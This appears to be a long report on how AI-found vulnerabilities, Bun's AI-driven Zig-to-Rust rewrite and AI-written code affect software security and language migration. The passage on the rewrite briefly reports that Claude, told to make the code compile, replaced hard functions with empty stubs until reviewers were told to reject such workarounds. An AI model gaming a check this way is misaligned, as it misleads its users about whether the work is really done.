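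The few remaining users have some options. Kicinski's team keeps the orphaned network code in a separate repository, and Torvalds said that developers could easily restore a driver "if there are actual users". Amateur radio operators can still use most modern software for their protocol because it runs outside the kernel, according to ICQ Podcast's *Linux Kernel Drops AX.25 and Amateur Radio Subsystem Support*. But a participant in Leemhuis's discussion pointed out that some users will learn of a removal only a year or more later, when the new kernel reaches them, and that others will keep running an old, vulnerable kernel that still contains the code.

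### Why nobody deletes a file system

Suppose maintainers spend 100 hours a year checking AI reports on a driver. If 20 people use the driver, that is five hours per user, and deleting it is easy to justify. If 100 million people use it, that is less than four thousandths of a second per user. Deleting it would also force those users onto other software, which may have as many flaws.

Maintainers of widely used code have to respond to the reports in ways other than deleting it. The kernel version that removed VME also included a large batch of changes to ext4, one of the most common Linux file systems. Its maintainer, Theodore Ts'o, said that AI had generated most of the bug fixes and that most of the other new code was tests for AI-generated patches. Torvalds complained about the batch's size and timing but kept it.

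When a project can't delete code, it may lose reviewers instead. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer gave up that work because AI patches wasted too much time. Every program on Linux depends on memory management, so that code will stay in the kernel however few people review it.

Old code can also survive if someone wants to maintain it. Kicinski had named the code for NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payments, as a burden alongside the amateur radio code, but it stayed because its former maintainer found someone to take it over. *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding* (Klotz, 2026) describes developers using GitHub's Copilot to clean up the driver for AMD graphics cards from the HD 2000 to HD 6000 series. AI can therefore reduce the work of maintaining an old driver as well as add to it.

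A reader of Tom's Hardware worried that a company could get a competitor's driver removed by flooding the maintainers with fake reports. This would be hard if the driver had many users and an active maintainer. It might work against a driver with neither, but few companies would gain anything from removing one.

### A proposal to drop projects that refuse AI reports

GNOME, a desktop that comes with many Linux systems, is written mostly in C and other unsafe languages. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026), by a GNOME developer, proposes that GNOME stop depending on projects that prohibit AI-generated vulnerability reports, and that those projects be required to leave the site where GNOME's developers share their code.

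Catanzaro mainly argues that AI now generates the overwhelming majority of vulnerability reports, so a project that bans AI reports might as well ban all reports. Projects usually compromise by asking people to rewrite the AI's report in their own words. Catanzaro thinks this would take months for someone with 100 flaws to report, and that most people would give up or publish the flaws elsewhere. He concedes that the reports are often too long, exaggerate the danger and occasionally include invented data. But he argues that attackers can run the same tools, so refusing to read the reports does not make anyone safer.

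The proposal would judge a project by how it handles flaws, whatever language it uses. That handling is easier to observe than the number of flaws, and a maintainer can change it in an afternoon. But the proposal would not lead anyone to stop using C. In talks in 2024 and 2025, Catanzaro argued that people would always fail to write secure code in unsafe languages. He now thinks AI scanning can solve the problem, which makes leaving C less urgent for him.

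The proposal comes from one developer, and GNOME would find it hard to enforce against the projects that matter most. If GNOME dropped a library, GNOME's developers would have to replace it or maintain it themselves. Some of the maintainers who ban AI reports are volunteers who already cannot keep up, and losing GNOME as a user would not give them more time.

### Why Bun's creator wanted to leave Zig

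Bun's developers, by contrast, found plenty of memory errors themselves and were tired of fixing them one at a time. Bun runs, builds and tests JavaScript programs, and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a low-level language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists some of the bugs the developers fixed in the last Zig version. They include use-after-free bugs, writes outside the intended memory, and leaks, where a program never frees memory it has finished with. In one bug, Bun saved the memory address of a network message and then ran some of the user's JavaScript, which could make that address invalid before Bun sent the message. The Edge browser flaw that Microsoft described in 2019 followed the same pattern.

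Such bugs were common in Bun because JavaScript frees memory automatically and Zig does not, so Bun's programmers had to keep track of which of the two was responsible for each piece of memory. They had planned to enforce stricter rules for this in Zig, but Sumner did not want to, because the code would become clumsy and the compiler would still guarantee nothing. In Rust, many of these mistakes stop a program from compiling, and the program frees memory automatically when the part that owns it finishes.

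Sumner wrote mainly about crashes and leaks, and did not suggest that users were leaving over security. As at Android, the engineers who dealt with the bugs made the decision. They had held off because switching would take so much work. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it. During that time they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

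AI removed much of that cost. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work. Anthropic owns the software, makes the model used to rewrite it and profits if other companies want to do the same. Sumner discloses the connection at the top of the post, but most of the figures about the rewrite come from him or his team.

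### Eleven days, step by step

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in Bun's Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other Claude sessions then read every data structure in the program to work out how long each piece of memory had to remain valid, because Rust's compiler requires this information and Zig code doesn't record it. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an AI-assisted analysis by a programmer outside the company, found that the resulting table had 2,253 rows.

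The aim was a literal translation that kept Bun's structure and behavior. Sumner tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each file, one Claude session wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

This separation caught some subtle errors. One was in new code that compiled and looked reasonable. The code called a library to close a communication channel, which the library would do a moment later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

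The first full run failed within minutes because the sessions were sharing a copy of the code and kept undoing one another's work. Sumner changed their instructions and divided the sessions among four copies, 16 to each. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet, and the compiler found about 16,000 errors. When Sumner told Claude to get everything to compile, it began replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He fixed this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

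The last stage depended on Bun's tests. They were in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one Linux system the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code on May 14, eleven days after starting, when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

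They did adjust some tests, however. michaellady found a late change to tests of how Bun handles deeply nested data. The Rust version used less memory for each level of nesting, so input that was supposed to exceed the limit no longer did. The reason is innocent, but it means that some of the tests were changed to fit the program they were checking.

### $165,000 and 19 regressions

The AI work up to the merge would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, three engineers would cost $750,000 for a year, more than four times as much. But the $165,000 leaves out Sumner's own time and everything after the merge. The first stable release came on August 20, 98 days after the merge, so the translation took about a tenth of the total time.

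By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In simplified form, one was:

```text
Zig:   assert(add_file(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected);
```

The two lines would look almost identical to a reviewer, and both add a file to a list and check the result. Zig's `assert` runs in every version of the program. Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users get, and here that also removed the call to `add_file`. As a result, Bun worked on developers' machines but failed on some users' machines.

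In another case, the translation introduced an error, but Rust limited the damage. Claude left in a temporary value that reduced the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the lower limit and triggered an old mistake from the Zig code that nobody had reached before. When the program tried to write just past the end of a list, Rust stopped it with a crash. The Zig version, as Bun's developers built it for Linux and macOS, would have overwritten neighboring memory.

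Part of the benefit in this example was available without a rewrite. Zig can make the same check, and Bun's developers had left it on for Windows. On Linux and macOS they had chosen a faster setting that removes it.

### 13,365 unsafe blocks

A literal translation of unsafe code contains a lot of unsafe Rust. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that developers could replace about 9,300 with safe code but would have to keep about 4,000, largely because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries such as Safari's JavaScript engine. In July, Sumner still put the number of unsafe blocks at about 13,000.

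Those blocks made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code. Android has the same share, but the comparison is misleading because Android's programmers write unsafe blocks one at a time, with close review, while Bun's were added in 11 days. michaellady found no approving review from a person on the merged change, although Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself, with the two versions side by side.

The 4% figure is reassuring only if the other 96% is really safe, and some of it was not. Rust's promise is that code outside unsafe blocks cannot cause undefined behavior, which is any action, such as reading freed memory, after which the language no longer guarantees what the program will do. To keep that promise, whoever writes an unsafe block must make sure that safe code cannot misuse it. In May a programmer reported that Bun broke this rule. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior,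 fails basic Miri checks* describes the example, which in simplified form is:

```rust
let text = Box::new(*b"hello");       // reserve memory
let path = PathString::init(&*text);  // remember where it is
drop(text);                           // free the memory
path.slice();                         // read it anyway
```

Rust's compiler would normally reject this program, because the third line frees `text` while `path` still depends on it. But `PathString::init` used an unsafe block to discard the information that connects the two, so the compiler accepted the program. The result was a use-after-free in code that contains no unsafe block of its own.

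The programmer confirmed the error with Miri, which runs a Rust program and stops when it misuses memory. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to mark `init` as unsafe. This makes the danger visible, but every programmer who calls the function must make sure that the memory lasts long enough. Other developers noted that the problem appears only when someone uses the function in a particular way. The example therefore proves that a count of unsafe blocks understated the risk, but not that an attacker could have exploited Bun. Bun's own audit also found safe functions that were wrong, and its first recommendation was to fix them before reducing the count.

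Translation can even create memory errors that the original did not have. While an exclusive reference to a piece of data is in use, the Rust compiler assumes that nothing else will change that data. This lets it speed up programs, for example by reading a value once and reusing it. Bun often runs a user's JavaScript in the middle of an operation, and that JavaScript can call Bun again and change the same data. If the Rust code holds an exclusive reference to the data while this happens, it may continue with an outdated value. Zig does not make this assumption about ordinary pointers, so the same steps could be correct in Zig and wrong in Rust.

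The AI sessions looked for this problem before the merge. According to michaellady, they found 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 errors by reading the compiler's machine code. The tests had apparently not revealed these errors. Developers changed how Bun generates much of the affected code, but michaellady found that one of the errors still seemed to be there two days after the merge. Another 46 places broke Rust's rules without yet causing errors, but a future version of the compiler could cause errors in any of them.

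### What passing tests cannot show

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, made the most serious objection to the rewrite. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of new code that people had not reviewed.

Sumner needed the tests to show that the Rust version did the same things as the Zig version, not to find the old bugs, some of which Rust's compiler was supposed to catch. But tests can show that two programs behave the same only on inputs that somebody thought to test. An attacker looks for other inputs, such as a file with an impossible length or a message that arrives at the wrong moment, and the two versions could behave differently on those even if they agreed on all 1.4 million checks.

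Rust's *Miri* tool can detect when a program reads memory out of bounds or after freeing it. Running the tests under Miri would help, and Bun's developers now do this for a growing part of the code. But Miri, too, examines only what a program does during a particular run. According to Rust's documentation, it cannot ensure that code is sound, which would mean that no safe code could ever misuse it. Miri also does not support networking, which is a large part of what Bun does.

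After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuously fuzzing all of Bun's parsers. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. One of the reviews found 36 flaws that an attacker might be able to reach. Developers rejected three of the automatic fixes, one of which would have added a new use-after-free. This fits 1Password's finding that AI-written patches often fail in ways that are hard to spot.

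This extra work makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from Rust. Kelley argues that programmers get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, and that Bun's team had not spent enough. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing part of the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley says the team had told Zig's developers that it was not fuzzing at all. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* suggests that the same AI effort could have gone into more disciplined Zig. AkitaOnRails, who also likes Zig, defends Bun's move to Rust as "understandable, serious, and well executed" in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026).

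The clearest measured gain is in memory leaks. A program that used Bun to build the same project 2,000 times ended up using 6,745 MB of memory with the last Zig version and 609 MB with the Rust one. But a leak rarely lets an attacker take over a machine. Sumner does not give rates of memory-safety flaws for the two versions, which would settle whether the Rust one is more secure.

### Bun since the release

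The Rust version of Bun has worked well in everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to it in June, two months before the stable release, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), called it reliable in August and said it was running on millions of developers' machines. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release fixed more than 2,900 issues, used less memory and started faster. The team also rebuilt other parts of Bun in the same release, including how it allocates memory, so these gains are not all due to Rust.

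Development has continued quickly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixed issues in October. A Japanese programmer who upgraded two small projects found that four things broke, all easy to repair (エンジニアノート, *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ*, 2026). At least one, a stricter check of the settings file, looks like a deliberate change rather than a translation error.

It is less clear whether people still understand the code. In August, Piirainen, a user who had moved all his work to Bun, counted more than 5,000 open proposals for changes. In the preceding month, Bun's AI account had made about 15,800 changes and Sumner 790. Sumner argues that anyone who knew the Zig code can follow the Rust code because the two look so similar. But the plan for removing unsafe blocks is to make the Rust code look less like Zig, which would make knowing the Zig code less helpful.

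### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

Bun's developers used AI to produce a working program first and postponed much of the work of making it safe. Older tools involve the same compromise. C2Rust translates C into Rust using fixed rules rather than AI, and marks almost all of the result as unsafe. The translated program works as before but keeps nearly all of its old flaws.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to skip this intermediate stage. In 2024 it announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a research program that aims to automatically translate C into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write and eliminate memory errors. DARPA expected researchers to combine language models with tools that analyze what a program does, since models alone often produced good translations but not always. This is much harder than what Bun attempted, because to write safe Rust the translator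 must work out which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory, and a C program may not assign that responsibility consistently.

The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called for an organization that would use AI to move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust by 2030. The proposed budget was about $100 million, or $1 per line. At Bun's 31 cents per line, the AI work would cost about $31 million, leaving about $69 million for people to choose the projects, write tests and check the results.

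The estimate therefore looks reasonable for the computing, but checking the code could cost far more. A programmer reading 300 lines an hour would need almost 3,400 hours, or close to two years of work, to read Bun's million new lines once. Reading 100 million lines would take more than 150 years, even if the Rust version were no longer than the original. A project that size would have to rely on automatic checks even more than Bun did, and most old C programs have much weaker ones.

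### Which programs can AI translate?

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded from Bun that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" but increasingly are not. He thought Bun could be moved to almost any language within a week or two. That may be true of Bun, but it had several advantages that many programs lack.

Bun's most important advantage was its tests. Many C projects have tests in C that call the program's internal functions directly, so a translator has to rewrite the tests along with the program and may make the same mistake in both. Bun's tests avoided this problem, and they needed only ordinary computers, so AI sessions could run them day and night. Testing a driver for an industrial controller or an old network card requires the device, and most maintainers of the drivers that Linux deleted didn't have one.

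Bun also had one owner, Sumner, who could decide to replace the whole program and merge a million lines in a day. The Linux kernel has hundreds of maintainers, each responsible for part of the code, and most of them would have to agree to a rewrite. Money isn't the obstacle, since at Bun's rate the AI work for the kernel's 19 million lines of C would cost only about $6 million.

A program's connections to other code also limit how much unsafe code a rewrite can remove. About a fifth of Bun was C++ and remained so, and its JavaScript engine is a separate C++ program. Memory errors in that C++ code can still affect every Bun user. A C library that thousands of other programs call must keep the same functions and data layouts for them, and those often pass bare memory addresses that safe Rust cannot check.

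Someone must also be willing to maintain the translated code. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for 20 years may not know Rust, and would have to take responsibility for code that nobody has read. If that volunteer leaves, users will have replaced a program that its maintainer understood with one that has no maintainer.

A widely used C library that has one volunteer maintainer and few tests is in the worst position. Too many programs depend on it for anyone to delete it, and without more tests, nobody could tell whether a translation was correct. AI would probably help such a library most by writing tests, which would make ordinary fixes safer even if nobody translated the code.

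## Do users leave insecure AI tools and AI-written software?

There is little evidence that people leave AI tools or AI-written software because of security, even though both should be much easier to leave than a widely used C library. Most AI tools are only a few years old, and a program that an AI wrote last week may have a single user.

### Attacks on LangFlow

Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 28 (about 6%) were in AI products. These products include tools for building models, connecting other software to them and running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Garrity, VulnCheck saw attackers use 10 of the 28 flaws against its decoy machines.

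Some of those attacks were on LangFlow, a free tool for assembling AI applications by connecting blocks on a screen. The attackers stole credentials, probably for paid services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other machines on the same network. They used two flaws, neither of which was on CISA's list when Garrity wrote.

Another LangFlow flaw, which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, got more publicity. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig saw attempts to exploit it on March 18, less than a day after it became public. CISA listed the flaw a week later, on March 25, and gave federal agencies until April 8 to install the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026).

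The episode would be a good test of whether bad news drives users away, but there seem to be no public counts of active LangFlow installations before and after it. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026) notes that LangFlow had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, but stars don't reliably show how many people still use a tool, because they are bookmarks that people have little reason to remove when they stop using it.

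### OpenClaw's downloads halved

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, often with access to all their files. It became popular very quickly in early 2026, and its security problems became public almost as quickly. By March 1, more than 1,184 of the roughly 10,700 add-ons in its directory were malicious, according to the security company Admin By Request (2026).

OpenClaw's downloads had fallen to about half their peak by April, according to Machine Heart's *Can OpenClaw’s Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Information. The fall is weak evidence that security drove people away, because users had other reasons to leave. Anthropic had raised its prices, which made OpenClaw too expensive for some long-time users. Daily updates kept breaking people's settings, and rival projects had appeared. Downloads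 are also a poor measure of how many people still use a tool, as they were for Firefox.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, defended its rapid updates as necessary because hundreds of teams were looking for vulnerabilities in the software. But companies including Tencent and Nvidia hesitated to move past a version from early March because they feared crashes. The frequent updates may therefore have left some users on older, less secure versions.

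Counts of OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet are no better as a measure of use. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 on January 31. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reported more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8, and SecurityScorecard later counted more than 135,000. The companies counted in different ways, so these figures don't show that use grew sixfold despite the bad news. Censys, for example, searched only for pages with the tool's two earlier names. Even a consistent series could mislead, because an installation drops out of the count when its owner puts it behind a secure connection, not only when the owner stops using it.

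### How often AI-written programs have flaws

The evidence about the security of AI-written programs is much better. Deng, Fan and Meng collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from a description (*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, 2026). AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. About 11% were live on the internet, and the researchers audited 200 randomly chosen web applications from that group.

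Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and testing whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, two of the researchers checked the remaining ones by hand and confirmed 1,186. At least one confirmed flaw appeared in 91% of the applications, and two thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. The most common kind, broken access control, affected 64% of the applications. In one application, the AI left a note to add the password check later, and the finished site logged in anyone who gave a registered email address.

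Deng and colleagues did not audit similar applications written by people, so the 91% figure does not show that AI is worse than a rushed amateur programmer. The applications also come from whatever models their makers happened to use.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest recent controlled test for comparing models. It has 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The researchers removed the vulnerable code and varying amounts of the code around it, then asked six agents to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. For five of the six agents, about 90% of the code worked. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%.

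One task was to import data from an uploaded archive written in YAML, a structured text format. Kimi K3 used a Java library's standard loader, which creates whatever kinds of object the file specifies. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe option and passed all the tests.

Every task came from a place where the original programmer had made a serious mistake, and the researchers favored difficult cases. The 25% success rate therefore does not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure.

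The agents did best on memory errors, writing code that was both working and secure in 34% of attempts. They did worst, succeeding less than 1% of the time, when security depended on an unstated rule, such as which data to keep private. A memory-safe language would not help with those failures.

### Do newer models write safer code?

Newer models write safer code, but progress is uneven. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short functions, following each company through three releases. Every company's newest flagship produced working, secure code more often than the first one tested.

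OpenAI made the most progress in reducing working but insecure code, which fell from 30% of attempts with GPT-4o (May 2024) to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). The share hardly changed for Google's flagship models because more of their insecure code now worked. It was 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some upgrades made security worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble overall. The test is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in the training data for some of them.

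GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that worked but was insecure 64% of the time on Wu and colleagues' tasks, about five times as often as on the short functions. Task difficulty can evidently matter more than two years of progress in models.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is more pessimistic. The models' average security pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the first report, although Veracode had by then tested more than 100 models over four rounds, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust AI-written code.

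The average can stay flat even if the leading companies' models steadily improve, because weak new models pull it down. Of the 11 models that Veracode tested most recently, six scored between 50% and 53%, while GPT-5.5 scored 68%. The average also depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting.

Asking for secure code helps more than switching between the leading models. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with one extra sentence, which asked the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. These are the shares of tasks with working, secure code:

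| Model | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

AI companies could also train models to do this without a reminder. *SecureVibe* (2026) taught agents to plan and test for security requirements that the user had not mentioned. The agents wrote secure, working code more often and did not become worse at ordinary programming.

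### A program with one user has no reputation

In a market for lemons, a good reputation can keep a secure product from being driven out, because customers learn from earlier buyers. But if a shop owner asks an AI for a program to track orders, nobody has used that program before and perhaps nobody else ever will, so it has no brand or reviews. If the owner never releases it, its flaws should not get CVE numbers either.

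AI-written software often has no maintainer. In half of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected, the first and last changes were no more than about eight days apart. Some were probably new and still being worked on, but others must have been finished or abandoned. The smallest applications also had the most flaws for their size, with 0.85 per thousand lines in those of up to 5,000 lines, compared with 0.22 in those of more than 20,000. However, only 15 of the 200 applications were that small, and they still had fewer flaws in total.

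The owner of an insecure site may not be the one it harms. One of the audited sites belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information.

The tool that writes the programs has a brand, so its reputation might take the place of the programs' own. In 2025, for instance, Lovable was named in the CVE catalog because sites it had generated did not properly restrict who could read their databases. Tests like Veracode's also give models a public security record. But in Wu and colleagues' results, choosing Fable 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol would gain a user less than half a percentage point, while the extra sentence improved GPT-5.6 Sol's result by more than 21 points.

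### Are one-user programs harder to attack?

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls programs that AI writes on demand "instant software". In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), he argues that outsiders will find them harder to attack because they usually have no copy to study, and because a program's flaws disappear when the user deletes it, perhaps after an afternoon.

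Attackers also lose the advantage of scale when a program has only one user. If finding a usable flaw costs $1,000, that is 10 cents per victim in a product with 10,000 users, but $1,000 in a program with one.

But Schneier points out that many of these programs will stay on networks for a long time, and that attackers can download any that people upload to shared libraries. He also thinks current instant software is generally full of vulnerabilities.

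Another weakness in the argument about scale is that AI tends to repeat its mistakes. Deng and colleagues traced the flaws they found to eight recurring patterns. If one in five sites lacks the same check, and testing a site for it costs $1, an attacker spends an average of $5 per victim without seeing any code. Schneier's argument is therefore strong for a program on its owner's laptop or a private network, but much weaker for a public website.

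### Which languages do coding assistants choose?

In Meyerovich and Rabkin's 2012 survey of programmers, existing code, available libraries and familiarity all influenced the choice of language more than safety did. AI assistants could strengthen these influences, because they are trained on far more code in popular languages, or weaken them by letting people use languages they don't know.

Early evidence suggested that assistants would favor what was already popular. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues asked eight models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to start projects that needed high performance, such as a trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. But Python manages memory for the programmer, so entrenching it does little harm to memory safety. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming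 Assistants* (2025) found that assistants performed better with popular languages and frameworks, but did not establish whether AI was widening the gap between these and less popular ones.

That disadvantage now looks small for Rust. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) found that five newer models did about as well in Rust as in Python or Java on 100 programming-contest problems. The three models with public weights did generate between 7% and 57% more text in Rust than in Python, though the smallest difference could be chance. At 57%, a task that costs $10 in Python would cost $15.70 in Rust, a difference few companies would notice next to a programmer's salary.

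People who start projects with AI do seem to be choosing Rust more often. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, compared projects created after August 2025 with older ones. Among the projects that used coding agents, these shares used each language:

| Language | Older projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 21.4% | 30.7% |
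| Python | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Rust | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| C | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| C++ | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Java | 3.1% | 0.7% |

Robbes and colleagues suggest that Rust suits agents because its compiler gives them detailed feedback on their mistakes. But Rust was becoming more popular anyway, and new projects can adopt it more easily than old ones. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and such tools may attract programmers who like Rust. Memory safety can't explain the whole pattern, because Java, which is also memory-safe, had the largest proportional drop in share.

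In existing code, assistants probably reinforce earlier choices. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave four agents small projects written in a style opposite to the one they preferred. The agents followed the existing style in 359 of 360 runs. The experiment tested details such as field naming, not choice of language, but an agent that copies even those details is unlikely to suggest Rust to a team that asks for a new feature in C.

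### Safe defaults and homemade logins

A library's default settings can matter as much as the language. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested code that checks the digital signature on a login token. In Go, 73% of the working programs were insecure because they did not require a particular signing method. In Python only 4% were, because the Python library requires the programmer to name a method before it will read a token. Python did worse with YAML files, where 80% of its working programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript programs, whose loader is safe by default. A library's maintainers can therefore make much AI-written code safer by changing one default.

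This works only if the assistant uses a library. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* gave Claude models requests such as "add caching" in four starter projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of choosing an existing tool 11% of the time, and Fable 5 did so 21.4% of the time. For logins, the share was 52% for Sonnet 4.5 and 64% for Fable 5. One reason was that some outside login services required an account that only a person could create.

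A homemade login system, like any other program with one user, has nobody else to find its flaws and send a fix. This is worrying because Deng and colleagues found authentication failures in more than half of the applications they audited. However, a flaw in a popular login library would not affect a homemade system.

Established tools can also be replaced. When Fable 5 chose a tool for handling databases in one type of web project, it picked Drizzle 13 times and the better-known Prisma once. Amplifying sells this kind of research to toolmakers, and the numbers for individual tools are small. But the results make it unlikely that assistants will always recommend whatever was most popular in their training data.

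### Are buyers moving to large suppliers?

If AI shortens the time between a patch and the first attacks, customers might prefer suppliers with enough staff to patch quickly. Park and Shih (2026), of the investment firm Forgepoint Capital, predict such a "flight to perceived safety" in *Margin of Safety #57*. They expect established companies and major open-source projects to gain and small suppliers to lose. They also expect some companies to hesitate to replace commercial software with programs that AI writes for them.

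The mechanism is plausible because a company that builds its own customer database must also patch it, and can't blame a supplier after a break-in. But Park and Shih give no figures for purchases or contract renewals. They also acknowledge that some large suppliers have kept their customers despite poor security, so moving to large suppliers would not necessarily make anyone safer.

Amplifying's data are mixed. Fable 5 chose the large payment company Stripe every time it picked a payment service, up from 91% for earlier Claude models, but across all categories it wrote more of its own code. These are an assistant's choices in starter projects, and a bank's purchasing department may choose differently.

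Sales or renewal records from before and after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, would be a better test. If security concerns were driving customers to large suppliers, those suppliers would gain customers faster after the announcement than before, and gain most where slow patching is most dangerous, such as in internet-facing software. If they gained equally everywhere, price or convenience would be a likelier explanation.

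## Will AI-found flaws speed migration, outpace it or make it less necessary?

Much of the software in use today is older than any AI assistant. The many flaws AI finds in this older code might make people migrate sooner, or might help attackers before anyone has time to migrate. They might also lead to so many fixes that migrating no longer matters much.

### Evidence for $22

In 2002, people who wanted programmers to give up C could offer general arguments and an occasional major flaw as evidence, but today they can use AI to scan the specific library they object to. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo had three models search three widely used open-source projects. The search cost about $303 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, $30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download.

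Outsiders can also see more of the evidence. Since October 26, curl's maintainers have asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team is overloaded and that openness lets more people help. More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity, so companies that use curl can now read nearly all new reports.

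Rewriting is becoming easier for projects with good tests, as Bun's 11-day translation showed. People have also used AI to rewrite curl in Rust, which Stenberg called an old joke made real.

Maintainers can force a migration by leaving. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, a C library for encrypted connections, have announced that they will stop maintaining it in April 2027. Stenberg doubted that a new team would appear in time and thought curl might have to drop support for the library by that summer. He doesn't connect the decision to AI reports, but more reports would make such departures more likely.

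This argument is weakest where it assumes that someone with the power to switch will read the evidence and act on it. Many of the organizations that Murciano-Goroff and colleagues tracked had not even installed free fixes.

### Half the old devices after six and a half years

In a few months, AI can find flaws in code that programmers need years to replace. Even in Android, most of the code was still in unsafe languages five years after the switch to safer ones began. Replacing devices in homes and factories can take even longer. If owners replace a tenth of them each year, about half of the old ones are still running after six and a half years.

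Bruce Schneier's CSO essay describes internet-connected devices, from security cameras to power-grid equipment, as particularly vulnerable. Their software tends to be old or poor, much of it has no dedicated security team, and some of it cannot be patched at all.

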